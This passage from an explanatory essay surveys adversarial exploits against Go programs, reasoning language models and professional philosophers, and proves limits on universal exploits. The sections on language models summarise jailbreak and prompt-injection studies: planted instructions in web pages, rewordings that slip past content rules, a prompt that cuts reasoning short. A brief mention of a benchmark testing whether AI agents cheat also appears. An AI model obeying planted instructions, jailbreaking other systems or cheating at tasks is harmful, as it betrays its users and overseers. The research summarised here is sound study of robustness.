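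The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how well current versions resist the attack. KataGo's software has continued to develop, and *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat at assigned tasks, uses version 1.18.2 as a Go opponent. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tried another way to train game players, using adversaries that look for real weaknesses instead of just sabotaging the game. The players became harder to exploit, but its experiments used much smaller games than Go.

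### Is the type of network to blame?

Most of these programs use convolutional networks. Wu suggested that such networks might learn a way of judging whether a group is safe that relies on local patterns and fails on large groups. If so, a network that can directly relate distant parts of the board might do better.

Tseng and colleagues therefore built a Go program around a vision transformer, a kind of self-attention network. They trained it from scratch on games against itself, so it could not have inherited the weakness from KataGo's games. It reached roughly the level of the best human players and won two of three games against professionals.

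The original adversary, with no further training, beat the new program in 2.5 percent of games at 512 steps. After retraining, it won 78 percent at 65,536 steps. The retraining took nearly three-quarters as much computing power as training the transformer program had. The retrained adversary also did well against a convolutional program trained in the same way, so the attack did not depend on the new type of network.

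The researchers isolated the error by constructing a small-board position that black was winning, in which the stones formed a loop. At 512 search steps, the transformer program estimated white's chance of winning at 79.9 percent. The researchers then swapped one stone, which broke the loop but left black winning, and the program's estimate for white fell to 1.7 percent.

With the type of network largely ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that misjudges loops trains against a copy with the same flaw. The copy rarely tries to capture a loop, so the program seldom loses a game through the mistake, and training does little to correct it. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but actual training covers only a tiny fraction of possible positions, and loops are rare in ordinary games.

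Another shared weakness fits this explanation. The transformer program lost only one game to a professional, after making mistakes in a complicated corner opening called the Flying Dagger. Early versions of KataGo also played this opening badly until Wu added examples of it to their training. The transformer program trained without those examples and seems to have developed a similar weakness independently, although one game is thin evidence.

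The evidence that self-play causes the weakness is still circumstantial. The programs share other features, including deep neural networks, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. A better test would be to train an equally strong program by another method, such as play against a varied population of opponents, and then attack it with the same effort.

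### More search helps, but only so far

KataGo is harder to beat when it searches further. The original adversary's win rate fell from 97.3 percent at 4,096 search steps to 82 percent at a million and 72 percent at ten million, though the last two figures come from only 50 games each. At ten million steps, a single move takes more than an hour on good home equipment.

Wang and colleagues also studied ten positions from lost games in which KataGo, using 1,600 steps, had made the decisive mistake. With 500,000 steps, it found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games it had lost using a million steps, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

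Extra search works better against some attacks than others. The gift attack succeeds only if KataGo searches enough to choose the gift but not enough to find the resulting loss a few moves later, so the attack's win rate drops sharply above about 1,000 search steps. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture. When the adversary beat KataGo at ten million steps, the mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games against a version using far less search.

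Two extra moves seem too few to defeat so much additional search. If a search considered ten moves at every turn, looking two moves further would take about a hundred times as many steps, but going from 1,600 steps to ten million multiplies the search by more than 6,000. The extra search probably fails because it relies on the network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions. If the network rates a doomed loop as safe, the search devotes few steps to the moves that would save it.

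People can avoid much of this calculation with a general rule. In a race to capture, a player can often tell who will win by counting each group's liberties, without working through every move. If a program's network has not learned to apply such a rule to loops, the program has to find the danger by searching.

### A weakness that amateurs don't share

Tseng and colleagues propose a standard called human robustness. A program fails it if, at some point in a game, a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently and intentionally do much better, without hindsight. All the defended programs fail, because an amateur could defend against these attacks almost every time, by capturing the group inside the loop or by declining to give away the two stones.

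The cyclic attack is strong evidence for the similar-models claim and a counterexample to the idea that an exploit shared by many capable programs must also work on people. It doesn't show that people have fewer weaknesses overall, because the researchers searched specifically for KataGo's mistakes. The best human players still lose ordinary games to KataGo, so they must make mistakes that it avoids.

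Becoming more skilled can even make a player easier to exploit. As the transformer program trained, it grew stronger at ordinary Go but also lost more often to the original adversary. A much earlier version of KataGo resisted some attacks better than later versions did. Pelrine's analysis suggests that the early version made so many unnecessary defensive moves that some happened to save its stones, even though it didn't recognise the danger. Human beginners do the same. Stronger players drop these moves because they usually waste a turn, and so lose the accidental protection.

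### Opponents that do not learn from a loss

A person who lost to this trick would remember it, and other players would soon hear about it. KataGo doesn't change between games unless someone retrains it. These experiments might therefore seem to show only that an attacker can beat an opponent that never adapts.

This is partly right. Pelrine could keep beating the same online program because it made the same kind of mistake each time. Retraining a program against a known attack also took much less computation than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as many. A program that kept learning while the adversary was looking for an attack could be much harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues suggested such defences but did not test them.

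Making attacks easier to find would reduce the defender's advantage, but it would also let developers train against more of them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that doesn't need to train a new adversary each time it looks for situations where game-playing programs fail.

Amateurs don't need to remember losing to the trap to avoid it, because the moves that save the loop are obvious even to someone who has played for a few months. Retraining gave KataGo many examples of the attack, which is something like a memory of its losses, but new versions still worked. The programs seem to have learned to handle particular shapes rather than the rule people learn, which covers all the variations.

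The comparison is also unfair to the programs, because their adversary could play repeatedly against an opponent that never changed and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Nobody can do this with a human professional. An attacker who could erase a professional's memory after every game, and keep playing for as long as the adversary's training took, might find a blind spot that no player has noticed. Dezfouli and colleagues took a small step in this direction by training adversaries against models that imitate people, but in much simpler games. It is well established that people can resist the cyclic attack, but we don't know whether they could resist an attack developed against them with the same effort.

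## Does more thinking protect a reasoner?

Extra search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove its blind spot. Reasoning in words might protect better, because a reasoner can notice that a sentence is irrelevant, or that an argument is a trick, and ignore it. Researchers have tested this on professional philosophers and on language models that reason before they answer.

### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

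A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would mislead such a model when added to any mathematics problem. Attacking a reasoning model directly is slow and expensive, so they developed their attacks against DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model that answers without long reasoning. They then tried them on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same company.

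V3 correctly answered 1,618 of 2,000 problems before any attack. For each of those 1,618, an automated attacker added words before or after the problem and revised them up to 20 times, stopping if V3 gave a wrong answer. It succeeded on 574 problems (35 percent), and 114 of those successful attacks (20 percent) also worked on R1.

Some of the 114 were not real mistakes. The researchers checked them by hand and found that only about 60 percent of the altered problems still meant the same as the original. R1's answer was wrong in about 80 percent of those. That leaves

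0.6 × 0.8 × 114 ≈ 55

clear errors, or about one for every ten attacks that had fooled V3. The two models also share a lineage, so this is transfer between relatives.

Rajeev and colleagues then chose three fixed sentences and added them to 225 new problems. One was advice about saving money, one was the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and one asked whether the answer might be around 175. R1 normally got 1.5 percent of the problems wrong. With the added sentences the figure was 4.5 percent, but this counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, three chances raise the rate even if the sentences do nothing. If R1's ordinary errors were independent, three attempts at each problem would produce at least one error

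1 − (1 − 0.015)³ ≈ 4.4 percent

of the time. Errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, which would make this figure lower, so the sentences probably did some harm. Taken singly, the question about 175 doubled R1's error rate and the savings advice raised it by 70 percent. The fact about cats appears to have had no effect on R1, although the study's abstract says it more than doubles the chance of an error. All these figures rest on very few mistakes, since 1.5 percent of 225 problems is only three or four.

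Longer reasoning can fail to help. In one example, R1 correctly answered 61 to a triangle problem, using 2,346 tokens (pieces of words). With the question about 175 added, it wrote seven times as much, ran into contradictions, and then answered 175 because the problem seemed to suggest it.

R1 dates from January 2025. More recently, *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models 60 problems from a graduate economics exam and found that adding an irrelevant passage lowered their accuracy. Models with no reasoning mode lost an estimated 2.6 percentage points more than models that reason by default, but the margin of error runs from about 3 points less to 9 points more. The study concludes that reasoning gives no protection, but its results are also compatible with a fair amount of protection.

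*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found a clearer benefit. On probability puzzles with counterintuitive answers, models generally did better when they wrote out their reasoning. But their accuracy fell when a well-known puzzle was retold with an unfamiliar story, and wrong hints misled even models that did well without hints.

### More computation while answering

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much computation the same model spent on an answer. Comparing different models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because they differ in other ways too. The team tested two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and did not train them to resist the attacks.

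In the simplest tests, the model received a mathematics problem and a block of text it was told to ignore. The attacker could write anything in the block, and tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the right answer or multiply it by 7. One attack filled the block with examples of the wrong behaviour. More examples made the attack more effective, but with any given number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In one transcript, the model wrote that it might be expected to answer 42, then noted that the examples were inside the block it should ignore, and solved the multiplication problem correctly.

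Longer reasoning also stopped most attacks that hid instructions in web pages. Sometimes a model needed a little reasoning to interpret what the attacker wanted, so additional reasoning made the attack more successful at first and then less.

Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much computation it was using. They collected 20 successful attacks at each of five computation levels, then tried each attack at the other four.

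| Computation level | Attacks from other levels that worked (%) | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 36 | 11 |
| Second | 30 | 17 |
| Third | 21 | 16 |
| Fourth | 20 | 16 |
| Highest | 19 | 23 |

More thinking made attacks harder to find, but a fifth of the existing attacks still worked at the highest level of thinking. Each percentage comes from only 80 attacks, so the differences between the last three rows are too small to show whether the benefit had stopped growing.

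Extra computation helped least when the rules were vague. In one test, an automated attacker reworded forbidden requests until they looked harmless, and it soon succeeded no matter how much computation the model used. Zaremba and colleagues think many of the answers didn't break the model's rules, and that the program scoring them was stricter than the rules. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but can't fix loopholes in the law.

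An attacker can also target the reasoning itself. One prompt made o1-mini cut its reasoning short, which left it more vulnerable to other attacks, though o1-preview mostly resisted. Attacks also succeeded more often in the 5 percent of cases with the longest reasoning than in a typical case, at all but the lowest setting. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model got stuck in unproductive loops. But a confusing attack could cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answer, so this doesn't show that the extra thinking caused the errors.

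### What longer reasoning adds

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models. They controlled the length of the reasoning directly. If a model reached the limit, they made it answer at once, and if it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

As Wu and colleagues raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the model QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35 percent of planted instructions to ignoring about 75 percent, and its success at protecting a secret rose from about 60 to 80 percent. Longer reasoning made little difference to whether models refused harmful requests, as Zaremba and colleagues had also found. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to the prompts, which explicitly told the models to ignore planted instructions, because a model with more room to reason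 was more likely to recognise that the rule applied.

But longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to write something it shouldn't. If each token had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of revealing a secret (a made-up figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 1 percent in 100 tokens and 80 percent in 16,000. In one test, Wu and colleagues measured how often a model's reasoning stayed free of content an attacker had tried to plant. For one version of R1, that rate fell from about 90 percent to under 20 percent as the reasoning grew longer.

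A bad idea in a model's reasoning matters if the attacker can read the reasoning, or if the model can use tools before it has finished thinking. It doesn't mean that the model reached a worse conclusion, because the model can consider an idea and then reject it. With more thinking, the models' final answers usually became safer or stayed about the same.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more against an attack when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. It also found that models that were already robust gained most. On this account, longer reasoning makes better use of protection the model already has.

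### Moral dilemmas for professional philosophers

Philosophers are a good test of whether reflection protects people, because examining arguments is their job. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, asked philosophers, other academics and non-academics to judge moral dilemmas in different orders. In one, Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, Push, someone can save the five only by pushing a person in front of the boxcar.

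People who see Push first usually say that pushing is bad, and then rate Switch about equally bad. People who see Switch first are more likely to accept it, but they still condemn Push. Among the philosophers, 73 percent rated the two actions equally when they saw Push first, compared with 54 percent when they saw Switch first. The order affected philosophers about as much as it did the other groups, and the 91 philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics were no less affected.

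Whether the two actions are equally bad can't depend on which one a person reads about first, so at least some of these answers must be wrong, whichever ethical view is correct. A person might learn something from the first case that rightly changes their view of the second, but that is less plausible for specialists who have known both cases for years.

The order in which philosophers saw the dilemmas also affected the principles they endorsed. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a side effect, which would explain why pushing is worse than switching. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first, but only 46 percent after seeing Push first. When the experimenters also varied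 the order of a second pair of dilemmas, the figures were 70 and 28 percent. Some philosophers seem to have judged the cases first and then chosen a principle to match.

### Asking them to reflect

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether careful thought would help. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with other graduate degrees. They asked half of each group to consider arguments on both sides and to think about how they would respond if the case were described differently. These participants also had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

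The dilemmas included a third boxcar case, Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path. Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. Programme A saves 200 of them for certain, while programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Both save 200 people on average. Some participants read the same options described by how many people would die.

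The table gives the percentage of participants who chose each answer. For the disaster questions, it counts only the first one each person saw.

| Answer | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch are equally good or bad (everyone) | 24, Switch first | 45, Push first |
| Drop and Switch are equally good or bad (everyone) | 46, Switch first | 70, Drop first |
| Choose the gamble (philosophers) | 32, "saved" | 79, "die" |
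| Choose the gamble (others) | 43, "saved" | 83, "die" |
| Accept double effect (philosophers) | 59, Switch first | 62, Push or Drop first |

Participants in the reflection group spent a median of 98 seconds on the first boxcar case, compared with 49 in the other group. Reflection did change their answers, making them less likely to rate two cases equally (39 percent, compared with 54). But it did not detectably reduce the effect of order or wording, in philosophers or in others. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or that they already had stable opinions about them, were swayed as much as the rest.

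The change of wording is a good candidate for a shared exploit. Persuasion experiments usually can't show how many people an argument persuaded, but a choice between two options gives a minimum. The philosophers were randomly assigned a version, so the 47-point gap suggests that at least 47 percent of them would have chosen differently had they read the other one. It doesn't show which answer would have been the mistake.

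The earlier result about principles did not recur, as the last row of the table shows. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had too few participants in the same conditions as before to test it properly, but the result is now much less certain than the effects on individual cases. Some of the wording effect might also be reasonable. If people take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200", the safe option is better in that version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts should know the numbers are exact, and that this reading doesn't explain why people answered differently when they saw the same question second.

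### Were these considered judgments?

Rini argues in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that experiments with famous dilemmas are a poor test of that expertise. Most philosophers have taught or written about these cases, so they should remember what they think. If the order in which the cases are presented still affects them, perhaps they never formed an opinion or have always been unsure. Rini also points out that most philosophers didn't show these order effects. Rini calculates from the 2012 results that order influenced 42 percent of philosophers, and 34 percent of ethicists, in whether they endorsed the doctrine of double effect.

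Rini distinguishes two ways philosophers might be experts. Their first reactions might be more reliable than other people's, or they might be better at recognising which reactions to trust. The philosopher John Rawls recommended building moral theories only on considered judgments, which are confident and stable. Someone could be good at identifying these judgments and still give an unstable response when a questionnaire requires an answer.

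The 2015 study partly answers this, because the philosophers who claimed stable opinions were no more consistent than the others. But these subgroups were small, and professionals may be reluctant to admit that their opinions are unstable. Philosophers also put far more thought into a paper, which colleagues will check for mistakes, than into a minute or two with a questionnaire. The experiments show that training and brief reflection are not enough, but they don't test philosophers' most careful thinking.

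In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five kinds of misleading framing on moral philosophers and the general public. Overall, the framings swayed both groups, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. A question about a disaster had the largest effect and was the only one that clearly swayed the philosophers on its own.

The philosophers may have had an advantage on another question, which described diverting a shark either as saving five swimmers or as killing a fisherman. The wording had a significant effect only on the public. But this result would not remain significant after correcting for the five framings tested, and a significant effect in one group alone doesn't prove that the groups differ.

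### Where training seems to help

*One Way To Do Philosophy* reviews evidence that people trained in philosophy score up to three times as high as others on tests of reflection, which have right answers. One well-known question says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, then asks what the ball costs. The right answer is 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

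Studying philosophy may not cause the difference, because reflective people may be more likely to study it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite a study in which a 40-hour course in formal logic did not improve students' performance on a standard reasoning puzzle. They suggest that training with feedback, or support from other people, may reduce bias more effectively, but they did not test either.

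Anyone who doubts their answer to the bat and ball question can check it by adding up the prices. The boxcar cases have no such calculation, so a philosopher who doubts a judgement about Push may only be able to consult the same intuitions again.

### Three kinds of protection

"More thinking" can mean taking more steps of the same process, checking it with a different process, or consulting other minds. The evidence is best for checking with a different process, although none of these experiments compared all three directly.

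More steps of the same process can correct random errors. Suppose a reasoner attempts a problem with two possible answers eleven times, makes errors independently, and takes the majority answer. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of error, the majority is wrong only 8 percent of the time. But if an exploit raises the chance of error on each attempt to 70 percent, the majority is wrong 92 percent of the time. Repetition therefore helps against an exploit that leaves the chance of error below 50 percent, but makes a stronger one more reliable. Real reasoning involves more than repetition, but KataGo's search had a similar limit because every extra step relied on the same network.

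A different process can catch an error that the first one would keep making. In the bat-and-ball problem, adding up the prices exposes the tempting wrong answer. The o1 models' best results also fit this description, because the models could check each instruction against a clear rule about which text to ignore. Feedback in the brain may play a similar role when people have unlimited time to look at an altered photograph.

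A check works only if it is independent of the error and the reasoner acts on the result. The philosophers in the 2012 study could have used the doctrine of double effect to test their judgements about the boxcar, but some seem to have adjusted the doctrine to fit their judgements. R1 found a contradiction in the triangle problem but still gave the suggested answer.

Other minds help a reasoner when they make different mistakes from its own. An amateur Go player can see the trap that KataGo misses, but another program trained the same way may miss it too. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* suggests that language models may find each other's wrong arguments especially convincing because those arguments closely resemble correct ones.

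Voting can make a shared bias worse. Suppose eleven philosophers, each as likely to choose the gamble as those in the 2015 study, vote on the disaster question without discussing it. The majority chooses the gamble about 99 percent of the time if they all read the "die" version, and about 10 percent of the time if they all read the "saved" version. The wording shifted individual choices by 47 percentage points, but it shifts the committee's by almost 90. The committee would do better to give each version to about half its members, since the two groups would probably disagree and could then ask why.

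## Can it be proved that every mind has an exploit, or that all share one?

A claim about all possible minds needs a proof, and several theorems give partial results, each under its own assumptions. Together they suggest that exploits are hard to avoid for a mind that makes any mistakes. The proofs that minds share exploits apply only to minds that are alike in some stated way.

### From ordinary mistakes to nearby ones

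Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a familiar weakness, which is that image classifiers make mistakes when random static covers a photograph. Suppose the static adds to each value in the photograph an independent random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gets a share μ of these noisy copies wrong. Then at least half of the noisy copies lie within a distance d of some picture that it gets wrong, where

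d ≤ −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Distance here means ℓ₂ distance. For an error rate of 1 percent, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so d is at most 2.33σ.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values, so the typical length of the static is σ√n, or about 388σ. Static of that length causes a mistake only one time in a hundred, yet a typical noisy copy is within 2.33σ of a mistake, a distance 167 times shorter than the static.

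The reason is clearest when the classifier errs on everything beyond a flat boundary. Only movement towards the boundary matters, and random static moves the picture by only about σ in any one direction, however many pixels there are. Nearly all of the static's length lies in the other 150,527 directions, whereas an attacker can move straight towards the boundary. Real error regions have more complicated shapes, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that, for a given μ, a flat boundary keeps the typical noisy copy as far from an error as possible. The bound therefore holds for any classifier that gives each picture a fixed answer.

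Becoming more accurate helps surprisingly little.

| Share of noisy copies misread | Distance to nearest error, at most | How many times shorter than the static |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33σ | 167 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ | 65 |

Only a classifier that never errs in the static escapes the bound completely.

The bound measures distance from a noisy copy. For the clean photograph, the same formula is exact only if the boundary is flat, but Ford and colleagues found that it was nearly right for several trained networks. In one case, they added static with a length of about 31 to a panda photograph, and a classifier mistook 0.1 percent of the noisy copies for a miniature poodle. A flat boundary would put the nearest "poodle" error 0.246 from the clean photograph. An attack found one at 0.189, and an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at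 0.024.

Ford and colleagues also assume that the static never changes the right answer, which is reasonable only while the picture remains recognisable. Within that limit, the reasoning should apply to people, who also misread noisy pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that human adversarial examples may be inevitable but need not be the ones that fool machines. The result is also less alarming for people than it sounds, because we would expect someone who can only just make out a noisy picture to misread some slightly different one.

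### Mistakes that overlap

The bound applies to each mind separately, so it doesn't show that any two minds share an error. Suppose mind A errs when the static pushes a picture more than 2.33σ in one direction, and mind B errs when the static pushes it more than 2.33σ in the opposite direction. Each misreads 1 percent of the noisy copies and has errors close by, but no picture fools both.

If the two minds make some of the same mistakes, the inequality also applies to the set of pictures that both get wrong. If their errors are independent, both misread one noisy copy in 10,000, and half of the copies lie within 3.72σ of a picture that fools both. Ten minds with independent errors would all misread the same random copy only once in 10²⁰ tries, and the distance is still only about 9.3σ, less than 1/40 the length of the static. Shared exploits can therefore be close by even when shared mistakes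 are too rare for anyone to observe. But the proof requires some overlap between the minds' errors, which their individual error rates don't guarantee.

### A theorem about transfer

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove that some changes transfer by assuming that the two classifiers usually agree. They suppose that a generator g produces every picture from a code z, a list of d independent standard normal numbers. The generator is smooth, meaning that similar codes produce similar pictures. In the simplest case,

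‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ L · ‖z − z′‖

for some constant L. The two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of pictures, and no label covers more than a share ½ − δ. Then, for a random picture, the probability that a single change of size η or less alters both classifiers' labels is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2) − 2δ

If the classifiers disagree on 5 percent of pictures, a change of size 2L is enough for at least 73 percent of all pictures. If the pictures are scaled so that their typical size equals that of their codes, about √d, and L is then 1, the change is 20 percent of a picture's size for codes of 100 numbers and 2 percent for codes of 10,000.

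The proof has four steps.

1. Choose a label, such as "cat". The codes for pictures that neither classifier calls a cat have at least half of the total probability, because the first classifier calls at most ½ − δ of pictures cats and the second can add at most δ.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, most codes lie close to any set that has half the probability. Most codes for cats therefore have a close neighbour whose picture neither classifier calls a cat.
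3. Since the generator is smooth, the two codes produce similar pictures. The difference between those pictures is the change that alters both labels.
4. Do the same for every label, then subtract the pictures on which the classifiers disagreed from the start, which costs at most 2δ.

Each assumption rules out a way for the result to fail. The limit on label size excludes a classifier that labels everything a cat, since its label would never change. If the classifiers often disagreed, a neighbour that changed one label might not change the other, and the result guarantees nothing once δ reaches ½. Without smoothness, a small change in the code could produce a completely different picture.

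The theorem guarantees a change of label, which need not be a mistake. The altered picture is one that the generator could have produced, so it might really show a dog. Even a perfect classifier can satisfy the assumptions, and its label would change only because the right answer had changed. The result implies a shared exploit only if the change is also too small to affect what the picture shows. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small changes can't fool human vision, then smooth generators with very long codes can't be a good description of natural images.

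The theorem also leaves much of the observed weakness unexplained. On CIFAR-10, its single-classifier version implies that changes of 10 percent of a picture's size can alter the label of at least a quarter of the pictures. In tests, changes of about 0.02 percent were enough for ordinary networks and 0.2 percent for an adversarially trained one. Part of this gap may exist because the bound is loose, but much more robust classifiers are probably also possible.

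Other proofs assume that each class of pictures spreads fairly evenly over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this assumption using the same photographs at several resolutions. It failed, because each class occupied an exponentially smaller part of the space as resolution rose. They cite a theorem by Pal and colleagues showing that robust classifiers can exist if classes are compact and far enough apart, but attacks still became easier at higher resolutions. It is unclear whether this is due to geometry or to the design of neural networks. The results don't directly refute Fawzi and colleagues' assumption, because images generated from short codes also fill only a tiny part of the space.

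### One attack against many defenders

In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) ask when the existence of an attack on each model implies that a single attack works on all of them. Their "single attack" is a procedure that can make random choices, so it can succeed where no fixed input does. In the earlier table of three minds and three inputs, each mind errs on two of the inputs. An attacker who picks an input at random therefore makes every mind err two-thirds of the time, although no one input works on all three.

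The theorem covers classification tasks that a sufficiently small program can learn. Let S be the size of a program, measured by the number of basic operations in it. Then at least one of two things exists:

- an attack of size about S that defeats every defender much smaller than √S, none of which can tell its questions from ordinary ones
- a defence of size about S that withstands every attacker much smaller than √S.

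The guarantees are modest. With one choice of constants, the attack makes every defender get at least 21 percent of the questions wrong, while the alternative defence might still get 54 percent wrong under attack.

The result can fail for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing text. Assuming certain cryptographic methods are secure, Gluch and colleagues construct a task where the attacker's advantage is slightly less than quadratic and neither option exists. Every fixed model has an attack that defeats it, but no single attack defeats every defender. On this task, a defender that does extra computation after seeing the question can resist attacks that would defeat any fixed model. The task is artificial, but it is a formal example of more thinking providing protection.

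The defenders here all have far less computing power than the attacker. The theorem doesn't cover minds above that limit, so it can't establish the claim for all minds.

### A sequence for every predictor

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a different kind of proof, one that doesn't depend on noise or geometry, against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define by a fixed formula how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) explains that no method can meet both of Putnam's requirements for an ideal one, which were that it detect any pattern a computer could generate and that a computer could carry it out.

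Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, gives a simple version. Let p be any program that reads a string of 0s and 1s and always predicts the next digit. Build a sequence by running p and reversing each prediction:

x₁ = 1 − p(nothing), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on

The predictor p is wrong about every digit of the sequence. But a program can generate the sequence by running p and reversing each prediction, so another predictor that runs this program gets every digit right.

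Take a predictor that guesses 0 first and then always expects the last digit to repeat. A second predictor always makes the opposite guess.

| Predictor | On 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | On 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, … |
|---|---|---|
| Expects the last digit to repeat | always wrong | always right |
| Expects the last digit to change | always right | always wrong |

A predictor clever enough to notice that the digits alternate can still be defeated, because the construction runs the whole predictor, including any pattern-finding and changes of strategy, before choosing each digit. Random guessing helps only partly. The sequence can always use the digit the predictor is less likely to guess, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

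Even a more capable predictor always has a bad sequence, though that sequence can be more complicated. The shortest program for the bad sequence is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for the predictor. Legg uses this to show that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex.

One way to avoid this is to give up computability. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes a weighted average of all computable predictors that would eventually learn every computable sequence, but no computer can calculate it. Sterkenburg relates this to the "no free lunch" principle in machine learning, that every learning method relies on assumptions that suit some situations and fail in others.

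It is debatable whether these sequences are exploits in a worrying sense. Either digit could follow the digits so far, so a wrong prediction may reflect missing information, as when a perfect forgery fools an expert. The error looks more like a flaw in the predictor if it persists after a million digits of a pattern that a short program could describe.

One sequence can also make several predictors err. For two predictors, each odd-numbered digit can be the opposite of the first one's prediction and each even-numbered digit the opposite of the second's, so each is wrong at least half the time. Cycling through k predictors this way makes each wrong at least once in every k digits. But no computable sequence makes every predictor err, because the program that generates the sequence also predicts it correctly.

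### A mind and its contrarian

The two predictors in the table always make opposite predictions, so exactly one of them is wrong about each digit, and their mistakes over n digits add up to n. A sequence can make each of them wrong half the time, but never both on the same digit.

The same reasoning applies to arguments. In the essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a mind in which a particular transistor signals acceptance of an argument. Someone could build a nearly identical mind with a device that reverses the signal at that moment. Yudkowsky concludes that whether an argument is compelling depends on the mind that processes it as well as on the argument.

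Yudkowsky uses the example against the idea that every mind must accept a good enough argument, but the example works equally well against a universal exploit. If an input makes a mind answer "yes" when the right answer is "no", that mind's contrarian answers "no" and is right. So if the contrarian counts as a mind, no input can mislead every mind about a yes-or-no question. When there are more than two possible answers, both minds could be wrong, but one could imagine a third mind that answers that input correctly.

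A claim about competent reasoners doesn't exclude the contrarian, which only has to differ from the original on the one input and can be as skilled everywhere else. Such a claim could reasonably exclude a mind that reversed all its answers, since that mind would fail at most tasks. To exclude the contrarian, the claim must specify what else the minds have in common, such as how they learn or how they weigh evidence, and it then applies only to minds of that type.

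The transfer theorem still holds if one classifier corrects its answer to a single altered picture, because other pictures nearby still change both classifiers' labels.

### From existence to an attack

An exploit can exist without anyone being able to find it. A random change of length 2.33σ moves a picture with 150,528 values only about 0.006σ towards any particular boundary, so an attacker who tries small random changes will almost never cross it. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, found that a classifier can be vulnerable near almost every data point even when tests with random noise detect nothing. An attacker can calculate the right direction from a network's parameters, but nobody has the equivalent for a human brain.

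The diagonal argument shows how to construct an attack, but the attacker must run an exact copy of the predictor at every step. For a person, that would mean a working copy of their brain. Gluch and colleagues limit the attacker's size, but their general theorem proves only that a given task has an attack or a defence, not which one.

The theorems also don't show that an exploit takes the form of an argument, so a reasoner that provably misreads some picture may not be misled by any argument. The results about pictures depend on a measure of distance between inputs and on small changes that don't alter the right answer. Arguments have no obvious equivalent, since adding the word "not" can make a sound argument unsound. The input that the theorems guarantee could be a pattern of static or a string of digits, and by the rotation argument, a pattern tuned to one mind's internal code may have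 no effect on another.

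## What do these findings imply for people and AIs who reflect for a long time?

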